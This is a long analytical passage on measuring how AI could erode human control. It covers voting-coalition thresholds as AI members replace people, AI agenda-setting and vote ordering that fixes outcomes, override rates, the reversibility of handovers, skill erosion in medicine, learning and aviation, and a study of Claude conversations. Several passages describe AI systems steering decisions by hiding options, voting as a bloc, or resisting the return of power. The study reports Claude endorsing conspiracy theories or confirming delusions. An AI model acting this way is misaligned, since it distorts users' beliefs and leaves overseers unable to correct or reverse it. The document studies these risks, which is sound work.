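| 1 | 80% | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 40% | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 20% | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The human share of seats falls by the same amount with each replacement, but human power to decide does not fall evenly. After the third replacement, no all-human group can make a decision, and an all-AI group can for the first time.

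This is a threshold in the strict sense, and it is unusually clear because it follows from the voting rule and can be identified before any failures occur. A different rule would move it. If decisions took four votes out of five, people would lose the ability to decide on their own at the second replacement, but the AI members would not gain it until the fourth. In between, each group could only block the other.

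People can also lose their majority without losing any seats. Suppose the committee keeps its five people and adds AI members. With four AI members, a majority is five out of nine, so the people can still carry a vote if they all agree. A fifth AI member raises the majority to six, so the people then need at least one AI vote even when they all agree.

Disenfranchisement alone can bring the committee to the formal end state without any AI members. If automation makes three of the five seats redundant and nobody refills them, the two people who remain must agree on everything, so they form a single minimal coalition. Power is then concentrated in fewer people.

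Counting all-human coalitions is misleading for larger bodies. In an assembly of 101 people, replacing ten with AI reduces the all-human share of minimal coalitions from 100 per cent to about 0.05 per cent, because almost any group of 51 now includes an AI. But the remaining 91 people can pass anything 51 of them support. A better warning sign is how many more seats people could lose before they needed an AI's vote. In this assembly, that number is 40.

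The count also treats AI members as separate voters. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few models may come to make decisions that millions of different people used to make. If two AI members of the committee run on the same model and always vote alike, they win unless all three people oppose them. If each person were equally likely to vote either way, the pair would be on the winning side 88 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for a member of a committee of five independent voters. A third seat would give the model a majority, so it would decide every vote.

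### Options that never reach the vote

Agenda control is harder to detect because people still cast every vote. Suppose an AI narrows 40 proposals for a city transport project to a shortlist, and a committee of five people chooses from it. Three members prefer a tram, which the AI left out. All ten minimal coalitions are still made up of people, so the committee looks fully under human control, but no coalition can choose the tram.

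A fuller count would include the AI's screening. To adopt the tram, the city needs three votes and a place on the shortlist, so every coalition that could adopt it contains the AI as well as three people. But this count requires knowing what the AI rejected. In a RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux stresses that people would not know about the options an AI had excluded.

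Sometimes an AI could control the result without hiding anything. Suppose the shortlist contains a tram, a bus line and a bridge, and the five members rank them as follows:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Tram | Bus | Bridge |
| Two | Bus | Bridge | Tram |
| One | Bridge | Tram | Bus |

The tram beats the bus by three votes to two, the bus beats the bridge by four to one, and the bridge beats the tram by three to two. If the committee votes on two options and then pits the winner against the third, the third always wins. An AI that only sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the project.

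This is a version of the voting paradox that Condorcet described in 1785. It depends on circular preferences, and members who knew the schedule could vote tactically to avoid the result. Removing an option from the list works much more generally.

Neither technique is new. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that limiting what others can discuss is a form of power, and committees have always relied on officials to prepare their options. AI screening reduces human influence only if it reflects the members' wishes less well than the officials did. A committee could check by adding a few randomly chosen options the AI rejected to each shortlist, without labelling them. If members picked these about as often as the AI's choices, the AI would be discarding options they value.

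### Why a seat may carry little influence

Every Act of the British Parliament needs the monarch's assent, so the monarch belongs to every coalition that can pass one. Yet no monarch has refused assent since 1708. People whose approval an AI system formally needs could likewise belong to every decisive coalition but have no practical effect on the outcome.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a more demanding standard. People must be able in practice to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, though they need not supervise every action. Holding a seat may help them do this, but it does not meet the standard by itself.

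Voting records do not solve the problem, because a member can be on the winning side of every vote without influencing any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, a man with no opinions who adopts those of whoever sits nearest. On a committee of three, he is always in the majority and meets the technical definition of a dictator, even though he only follows. An AI member that copied the majority would also be on the winning side every time. Measuring its influence would require finding out what the committee would have decided without it.

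A more serious limitation is that most social decisions have no written rule. No coalition votes on the price of bread or on which ideas become popular. Much of the feared loss of human influence in the economy and culture would happen through such unplanned outcomes, which a list of coalitions can describe only by analogy.

The model is better suited to courts, parliaments and company boards. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes shareholder votes as a test bed for AI representation, partly because fund investors usually leave their voting to asset managers. The threshold in these votes would depend on turnout. If the holders of 60 per cent of a company's shares voted, AI representatives voting together with just over 30 per cent of the shares could carry an ordinary motion. It would also matter whether the representatives followed shareholders' instructions or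 chose for themselves.

### Overrides, time to decide and scope of authority

Boudreaux suggests practical warning signs that do not require a voting rule: how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time and space they have to decide, and whether the AI has authority over one task or many. He puts more weight on the trend in each than on any single reading.

The override rate is the easiest to count but, like a high approval rate, it is ambiguous. If people never override a correct recommendation, the rate equals the AI's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that people catch. An office whose rate falls from 8 to 1.6 per cent could therefore be in either of two very different situations:

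| Situation | AI error rate | Share of errors caught | Override rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |
| After, if the AI has improved | 2% | 80% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| After, if reviewers have become careless | 10% | 16% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

Planted errors would show which had happened, but they work less well for matters of preference, such as whether a city should build a tram. If the council always accepts the AI's advice, the AI may have learned the council's preferences or shaped them.

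People may also accept advice because of the way an AI presents it. The Atlantic Council's *AI agents promise a life free from friction* (2026) argues that fluent answers create false certainty when they omit the AI's uncertainty and reasoning. Boudreaux worries that he will tend to accept whatever a model gives him, so he sets out his own ideas before consulting one.

An organisation could turn that habit into a measurement by asking staff to record a provisional decision before they see the AI's. It could then count how often they switch and check whether switching improves the result. This would take up some of the time the AI saves, so it makes more sense for a sample of cases than for all of them.

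Time to decide is most informative when it is very short. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of about 300,000 claims they rejected using a computer system. Cigna disputed the account, but if the figure is right, those doctors cannot have read the files. Longer times prove much less, because a reviewer may leave a case open for ten minutes while thinking about something else.

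Scope can change before either of the other signs does. A benefits office might let an AI sort claims, then set payments, then choose which claimants to investigate, and its managers could see each extension in the system's permissions. But a simple count of tasks would give sorting claims the same weight as setting payments.

### Minimum participation and the way back

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes areas, such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. They want each minimum to reflect what legitimacy and reversibility require in that area. They also suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat coalition composition as a dimension of AI risk, alongside reliability and security.

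The wording of such a minimum matters. If every decisive coalition must include a person, people have a veto. For people to be able to act without an AI's consent, the rule must instead require that some decisive coalition consist entirely of people. For example, if a decision needs four votes out of five and two of the voters are AIs, the three people can block a decision but cannot make one alone. Their veto is enough to prevent a missile launch, but not to shut down an AI that already runs a power grid, because the group would have to vote for the shutdown.

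Minimums for voting would also not affect who controls the agenda. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, argues that societies cannot outsource agenda-setting, the forming of a common will or the final choice without undermining what makes these democratic functions worthwhile. On that view, the selection of options to vote on needs as much protection as the vote itself.

Staffing is another obstacle. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes the judgement in its title to an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture. An understaffed agency could still meet a participation minimum by approving everything quickly.

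Even where people keep their majority, they may lose the ability to reverse earlier handovers. Boudreaux gives three reasons why the end state could be irreversible: the AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might lack the skills to take it back, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complex. The first obstacle can arise early. Suppose the committee of five takes ordinary decisions with three votes but needs four to replace a member. After the second replacement, the three people still control ordinary business, but they can no longer remove an AI member without an AI's vote. To keep the ability to reverse course, the committee would have to stop at one AI member.

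*Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) studies the related case of groups that use their voting rule to decide whether to replace that rule. Gafni calls a rule self-maintaining if no alternative can win such a vote. Most real committees are less locked into their rules, because a legislature or a company's owners can dissolve them. That safeguard would be much weaker if AI systems also held decisive votes in the legislature or among the owners.

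Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which depends on keeping human expertise, institutional knowledge and the procedures people use to deliberate together. A committee could test this by giving its AI members' seats to people for a month, just as a city could run its benefits office without AI for a week.

RAND is also developing agency audits, which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. One possible design would give several groups of people the same case, with some groups seeing every option and others seeing a shortlist from the new model. Comparing their choices could show whether the model steers people, but not whether an employer would later use it to shrink a team of five to one, because that depends on the employer.

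### An index of power among people

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of how AI shifts power between groups of people. It defines power as a relation among human actors in which what some want affects what others do. Its four main groups are academia, civil society, the technology sector and government.

For each pair, the index would describe one group's power over the other in six dimensions:

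| Dimension | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources the group can draw on | A company's data and money |
| Means | How it uses them | Funding university research |
| Scope | Which behaviour it can affect | The topics that academics study |
| Degree | How far it changes the probability of an action | Raising the chance of a project from 30 to 50 per cent |
| Cost to the influencer | What exerting the influence costs | The research grant |
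| Cost to the influenced | What complying costs | Giving up another project |

The index and RAND's measures each miss something the other could detect. If one company appointed all five people on a committee, the coalition count would show complete human control, while the index could reveal the company's dominance. If the company's directors then began to follow whatever their AI recommended, the index would still attribute the power to the company. RAND's framework can include AI systems as members or agenda setters, but somebody would have to notice that they had taken on that role.

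The index is still a concept without published scores. Kim and colleagues recommend settling its contents by the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymous questionnaires over several rounds, seeing a summary of the panel's views each time, until their answers stabilise. The work would be considerable, since six dimensions for each of the 12 one-way relationships among four groups make 72 entries. Some indicators would be crude. Kim and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that counting a group's press releases does not fully capture its ability to set the political agenda.

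They do not treat equal power as the goal either, because governments, for instance, should arguably have more power than technology companies over regulation.

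## Loss of human skills

People need skill to supervise AI, and giving them back a decision achieves little if they no longer know how to make it. A doctor who cannot recognise a tumour on a scan cannot tell when an AI has missed one, and cannot take over if the hospital switches the AI off.

The candidate control variable is *unassisted performance*, or how well people do a task without the AI they normally use. Ordinary records don't measure it, because people whose skills are fading can still produce good work while the AI is running.

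*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish IT company whose accountants had relied for more than a decade on software that calculated the depreciation of equipment and other fixed assets. In 2015 the company switched to a general accounting system without this feature. The accountants had to relearn the calculations and do them by hand, and they thought mistakes were likely. Their loss of skill became apparent only after the software was gone. The study is based on 18 interviews and no tests, so it can't show how much skill the accountants lost or regained.

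*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) found that workers and managers may both fail to notice skill erosion, so opinion surveys are a poor substitute for testing. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses in a US survey worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. These figures don't show which respondents, worried or not, are losing skills.

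### Two studies of colonoscopy

Colonoscopy is a good place to look for lost skill because clinics already record how often doctors find adenomas, the polyps that can turn into cancer. The doctor draws a camera back through the patient's colon and looks for polyps, while AI software marks suspected ones on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

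*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors, each with experience of more than 2,000 colonoscopies, at four Polish clinics. The clinics introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial in which the date determined whether it was switched on. The paper compares colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

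*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway as they worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Neither group was significantly worse in the third phase than in the first.

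| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures analysed | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, about a third of them with AI |
| When doctors worked without AI | On some days, while using it on others | For a whole phase, after the AI had gone |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma of any size, or a cancer | Any polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Rate before AI | 28.4% | Experienced 28.3%, less experienced 31.9% |
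| Rate with AI | 25.3% | Experienced 26.7%, less experienced 39.5% |
| Rate without AI, after exposure | 22.4% | Experienced 27.2%, less experienced 36.3% |
| Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | Experienced 0.93 (0.76–1.12), less experienced 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that doctors became less likely to find something.

The Polish figure for procedures with AI is a reason for caution. In a randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about 20 per cent, which would have taken the Polish doctors from 28.4 to about 34 per cent. Instead, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of procedures with the AI on. Perhaps they had become less attentive whether or not they were using the AI. But the patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free slots for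 people on their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 before the AI arrived to 1,382 afterwards, including those with AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but could not adjust for differences that the clinics did not record.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), an independent appraisal, adds that the study has no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera. Doctors who hurry will miss adenomas even if their ability to recognise them has not declined. The clinic with the highest initial detection rate, 39.7 per cent, also had the largest fall, about 12 percentage points. Part of that fall would be expected if the clinic's rate in the first three months had been high by chance.

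The Norwegian result has a different weakness, in that finding no significant loss does not rule one out. Pedersen and colleagues designed the study to have an 87 per cent chance of detecting a change of five percentage points. For the experienced doctors, the interval reaches down to an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent. The interval excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69, but a ratio of 0.8, or a fall of about four points, is compatible with both studies.

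### What could reconcile them

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect is real but temporary. The Polish doctors alternated between days with AI and days without it. They may have grown used to the help and looked less carefully when it was missing, whereas the Norwegian doctors knew that AI had been removed permanently and adjusted. This would be a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill. The explanation is consistent with an eye-tracking study that both teams cite, in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was helping.

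A Japanese study counts against this explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers three years at a hospital that had AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. The doctors worked both with and without AI, much as in Poland, and their unassisted detection did not decline. However, ordinary improvement over three years could have hidden a loss of skill, and the researchers say in their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the studies differ too much for a definitive conclusion.

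The choice of outcome measure could also matter. AI helps most with small polyps, and the Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 millimetres. If doctors had stopped noticing tiny adenomas, only the Polish measure would have shown it. The number of advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) per procedure did not fall in Poland: it was 0.062 before and 0.063 after. On this reading, both results are right, and the loss matters less to patients than a drop of six percentage points suggests.

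It is also unclear whether the experienced Norwegian doctors ever relied on the AI. Their detection rate did not rise while they had it, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. If they ignored it, they had little to lose when it was removed. The less experienced doctors benefited from the AI, so they are a better test of dependence. But they also gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

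The evidence that AI erodes this established skill is weak. Only the Polish study, of the three, found a loss, and that loss has another plausible explanation. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that more research is needed to confirm the effect. The Polish study also has only two measurements, taken a few months apart, so anyone fitting a model to them has to assume the shape of the decline.

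### Experiments with learners

Randomised experiments give clearer results than the clinics do, though over much shorter periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 1,222 people in total. In the first, one group worked through 12 fraction problems with a chatbot that gave answers on request, and a control group worked alone. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57 per cent of these and the control group 74 per cent.

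That gap is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, and someone who was bad at fractions could solve three with the chatbot but not alone. This removed 3 per cent of the AI group and 26 per cent of the control group, which left the control group with fewer weak participants. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested everyone before the practice began. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions, which they removed at the same time as the chatbot. The AI group then scored 71 per cent and the control group 77 per cent. With three test problems each, the difference is about one correct answer for every six people. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the scores were 76 and 89 per cent respectively.

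How people used the chatbot seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they scored 65 per cent on the test. Those who had asked for hints or clarification scored 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. This doesn't show that hints are harmless, because people chose for themselves what to ask. Those who had the chatbot and didn't use it scored 89 per cent, far more than the control group, although both had worked alone. The people who chose to do without it were probably more able or more determined, and those who asked for hints may have been too.

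Some participants may simply have stopped trying. They received the same pay however many problems they solved. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 20 per cent of the test problems, compared with 11 per cent in the control group. In the second experiment, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) paid 124 participants for correct answers to logic puzzles, which involved working out the order of six objects from clues. One group had no AI. The other two could ask an AI to reveal an object's position, losing 0.1 points per request in one group and 0.18 in the other. After 20 minutes, the researchers removed the AI and all participants solved further puzzles alone.

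All three groups improved. The number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without AI, by 1.66 with expensive help and by 1.32 with cheap help. A shortfall this large would turn up by chance almost one time in ten if cheap help made no difference. Final accuracy was about the same in every group, but the people who had had cheap help were slower. The share of time people spent thinking before they asked for help predicted their improvement better than the number of requests did. People's scores with AI overstated how well they did later without it.

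Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested a task closer to real work. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to build two features with Trio, a Python library none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the code for them. In a quiz straight afterwards, without AI, this group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group finished the task about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

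The largest gap was in debugging, the skill of finding out why code fails. In its account of the research, Anthropic suggests that the engineers without AI did better because they ran into more errors and learned by fixing them. Participants who left all the coding to the AI averaged 39 per cent, while those who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65 per cent. These groups had four and seven members, who chose for themselves how to use the AI, so the comparison is only suggestive.

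Some evidence covers longer periods. In a trial reported in *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch* (2025), André Barcaui gave university students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a topic. Those who had studied with ChatGPT scored 57.5 per cent, compared with 68.5 per cent for the others. However, in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those trained conventionally, though the study compared only six doctors. Trainees may learn what polyps look like when AI points them out, whereas an AI that writes a whole program leaves the user little to learn from.

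### Three things that look like lost skill

A low score without AI can mean that people have lost a skill, never acquired it, or are temporarily making less effort. Refresher courses may restore a lost skill, but people who never learned it need proper training, and those making less effort may need only a warning that the AI is off.

| What happened | Evidence | Period covered | Has anyone measured recovery? |
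|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of an old skill | Fall in Poland but not in Norway or Japan; accountants' own accounts | Three months to more than a decade | Norway tested doctors after removing AI but had found no loss to recover from; the accountants relearned, but nobody tested them |
| Failure to acquire a new skill | Lower quiz scores in Shen and Tamkin and in Barcaui; slower improvement in Wu and colleagues | Under an hour to 45 days | No |
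| Less effort for a few minutes | More skipped problems in Liu and colleagues | About 15 minutes | No |

The evidence is strongest for failure to acquire a skill, at least when AI does the part of the work that teaches it. Even there, nobody has yet followed learners for years to see whether they catch up. Liu and colleagues' results probably reflect both missed practice and reduced effort, which they couldn't separate because they tested people immediately. They suggest that such effects might accumulate with daily use, but a 15-minute session is too short to show that.

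### Which skills people can afford to lose

People have given up many skills without losing control. For example, few adults can do long division quickly, but relying on calculators has not disempowered them. Penttinen, in *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, accepts that organisations must let go of obsolete skills to benefit from automation. Losing skills becomes a problem when people remain accountable for work that they no longer understand well enough to step in if the automation fails.

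The calculator is a reassuring example because its errors are rare and mostly come from the person pressing the keys. Someone who has forgotten long division but has a feel for numbers will still notice that a restaurant bill is ten times too high. So estimation is the skill to protect. For other work, one can ask what a person must know to notice a serious error, and what they must be able to do if the AI is unavailable.

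Noticing errors often takes less skill than doing the work. An editor can see that a chapter drags without being able to write a novel. But it may be hard to learn to notice errors without doing the work. If Anthropic is right about how the engineers learned to debug, people learn to check code partly by writing bad code and fixing it. A company that hired junior programmers only to review AI output might find after some years that they could not write code or review it.

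Supervising AI also takes more than competence at the original task. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. They scored 74 per cent without GPT-4 and 76 per cent with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors gained almost nothing from a tool that outperformed them, so they evidently did not know when to follow it. A test of unassisted diagnosis would not have revealed this. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 Microsoft developers, in which 37 per cent described using AI for work they previously could not do. These developers are gaining abilities, but according to the paper, AI supplies skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, which leaves the judging to people who may be new to the subject.

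Taking work back from AI requires enough people who still know how to do it, and a minimum number is fairly easy to justify. Suppose a region's hospitals have 3,000 urgent scans a week and a radiologist working without AI can read 250. If the AI failed, the region would need 12 radiologists who could manage alone. If only 60 per cent of its radiologists pass a test without AI, it must employ at least 20. This minimum is based on the workload, so it can be set without first finding a tipping point. A small reserve of people can preserve a skill that few need, provided that they keep practising and somebody can still teach it.

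### What airlines do about it

Airline pilots have worked with capable automation for decades, and their profession has the most experience of testing how much manual skill remains. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 airline pilots as they flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. The study compared different pilots rather than following the same pilots over time, but the group with less recent practice was the less precise one.

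*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), by Stephen Casner and colleagues, reports which skills had faded among 16 airline pilots tested in a Boeing 747 simulator at different levels of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. If this holds in other fields, a test of routine manual work could miss the losses that matter most for supervision.

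Aviation regulators require both practice and proof of skill. In the United States, pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days before they carry passengers. European airlines check their pilots' proficiency every six months, usually in a simulator, where instructors can safely test how a pilot handles an engine failure. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. The practice rule is easy to enforce, but three smooth landings on clear days are weak evidence of how a pilot would cope in an emergency, so the simulator checks are needed too.

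Most other professions could not copy this directly. A pilot may have seconds to take over, whereas a tax office might have weeks. Airlines also have simulators that reproduce the job closely, and few such simulators exist for lawyers or civil servants.

### What a skills measure would look like

A professional body could test a random sample of its members each year on tasks that matter for safety or for keeping a service running. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that hospitals record performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and schedule periods of practice with the AI off. A third useful indicator would be how many planted AI errors people catch.

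Tests of unassisted skill need supervision. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive-programming site that does not enforce limits on AI use, and linked them to the entry lists of supervised, in-person contests that ban AI. Two programmers can produce equally good work with AI when only one of them has learned anything, so a profession that judged skill from everyday output could not tell them apart. Yao's results suggest that the supervised contests tend to admit the one who has learned.

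Testing doctors without the AI on real patients is harder to defend, because a patient might lose the benefit of the AI. Recordings of past colonoscopies with known adenomas would avoid this, but they would test only whether doctors can spot adenomas, not how well they handle the camera. For tasks where switching the AI off is safe, examiners could compare how people perform in an announced test with a reward for doing well and during an unannounced morning without the AI. If people do well in the announced test but badly on the unannounced morning, they still have the skill but have stopped paying attention.

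A profession would need to test about 1,100 people in each of the two years to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from 80 to 75 per cent. Smaller professions could test the same people repeatedly, which cancels out many of the differences between individuals. Retesting those who fail, after a refresher course, would supply the missing figures on recovery, including how long it takes.

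Newcomers' skills need to be scored separately from those of the whole profession. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI adoption mostly show people using skills they already have, and show little about whether the next generation is developing any. An average over the whole profession also hides newcomers' skills. Suppose 1,000 practitioners score 80 on average, and each year 50 of them retire and are replaced by 50 newcomers who score 60. The average falls by one point a year, which is easy to dismiss as noise. After ten years it is still 70, but half of the original practitioners, who could have taught the newcomers, have retired.

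## Personal judgement and culture in chatbot data

People can keep their skills and still stop using their own judgement. Someone who is able to decide whether to leave a partner may let a chatbot decide, and no test of unassisted performance would detect the change. *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by researchers from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, looked for such cases in 1,499,397 Claude conversations from one week of December 2025.

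### What counts as disempowerment in a conversation

The study defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Its example is a resident deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could wrongly tell the resident that the site is scrubland, press them into ranking economic needs above wildlife, or draft a public comment that misstates their position. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS are not disempowered under this definition.

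A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, or whether a conversation could have one of these effects. Doctors have this potential over patients because they control prescriptions and explain the illness, but most use that power in the patient's interest. The researchers recorded *actual* disempowerment only where the user gave signs of it. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me". Others had ended relationships because of a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed.

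The study also rated four amplifying factors, which are not harmful themselves but may make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as a personal crisis. Disempowerment potential was more common in conversations where these factors were more severe.

AI models analysed the conversations, and no person read them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233 (7.35 per cent). A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one from "none" to "severe" using written criteria. For beliefs, failing to correct a minor error counted as mild and confirming a delusion as severe. The models also summarised common patterns without identifying anyone.

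Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Signs of actual disempowerment were rarer. They appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations for beliefs, in 0.018 per cent for actions, and in none for value judgements. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret a message seldom return to tell Claude.

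The severe rates could be too high, however. A commenter on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a forum post announcing the study, suspected that false alarms alone might exceed a rate this low. The severe rate for beliefs, 0.076 per cent, amounts to about 1,140 conversations. If Opus wrongly rated just 1 per cent of the 110,233 conversations as severe, it would produce about 1,100. On 50 test conversations, its ratings matched a person's exactly 74 per cent of the time and were within one level 96 per cent of the time. That is reasonable agreement, but 50 conversations are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Severe cases almost certainly exist, given what the summaries describe, but their frequency is uncertain.

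### A rising trend and satisfied users

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential increased between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. The share also rose within high-risk topics, so a change in topics cannot fully explain the increase.

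A change in who gives ratings might explain a rise in the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential. Suppose 100 rated conversations include 50 complaints about wrong answers and four with disempowerment potential. If a better model cuts the complaints to 20, the total falls to 70 and the share with disempowerment potential rises from 4 to 5.7 per cent, although nobody has become more dependent on the AI.

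Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favourably than average. Ratings were below average when people showed signs of having acted against their own values, but people who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly. Customer satisfaction would therefore be a bad substitute for this measure, because it can rise as people's judgement gets worse. It is also a risky training target. The researchers tested a preference model, which scores answers during training by how likely people are to prefer them. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were.

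### Heavy use and high risk lie in different places

The risk varied greatly by topic. A conversation can belong to several fields, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. Ranges show where the paper and Anthropic's summary differ.

| Field | Share of conversations | Moderate or severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Software development | About 40% | Close to 0% |
| Education and career | About 38% | Under 1% |
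| Business and finance | About 26% | About 1% |
| Healthcare and wellness | Under 8% | 5–6% |
| Society and culture | Under 8% | 5–6% |
| Relationships and lifestyle | Under 8% | 8–9.5% |

The total amount of AI use is therefore a poor guide to the risk. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a week, of which 400,000 concern software and 50,000 concern relationships. If 0.1 per cent of the software conversations and 8 per cent of the relationship conversations have disempowerment potential, that makes 400 and 4,000 risky conversations respectively. Doubling software use would raise total use by 40 per cent but add only 400 risky conversations, while doubling relationship conversations would raise total use by only 5 per cent but add 4,000. Adoption figures already don't separate empowering from disempowering use, and anyone relying on them here would also focus on the wrong field.

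The low figure for software is partly due to the study's design. The screening removed purely technical conversations, and the definition covers only actions that involve a person's values. A programmer who no longer understands the company's payment system could have lost a lot of influence over it without saying anything that Opus would flag. The contrast shows where personal judgement is most at risk, but it does not rule out other kinds of disempowerment in software.

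### Why many affected people are not a collective loss

A rate below one in a thousand can still produce large numbers. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the researchers calculate:

$$100{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00076 = 76{,}000$$

That is 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential to distort beliefs, or almost 28 million a year. The number of people would be smaller, because someone with a delusion may have many such conversations a day. The calculation assumes that other chatbots and their users behave like Claude and its users, which nobody has checked.

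Chatbot errors could affect millions of people without humanity losing influence, because the direction of the errors matters more than their number. If a chatbot persuades one person to leave a good marriage and another to stay in a bad one, both suffer, but courts, elections and markets respond to people as much as before. Suppose 300,000 voters follow a chatbot's advice in an election between two candidates. If the advice pushes each voter toward a random candidate, the pushes largely cancel out and typically put one candidate ahead by about √300,000, or roughly 550 votes. If it pushes everyone toward the same candidate, that candidate leads by 300,000.

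The study did not measure whether Claude pushes people in a common direction. Researchers could measure this by recording which option Claude favours when many users face the same kind of choice. A strong and growing bias towards one option would be better evidence of lost collective influence than a rise in the number of severe cases.

The researchers suggest another way individual loss could become collective. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' output no longer reflects their members' values. Important economic and cultural work would then drift away from what people want. This is a conjecture, and the conversation data do not test it.

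### What the transcripts leave out

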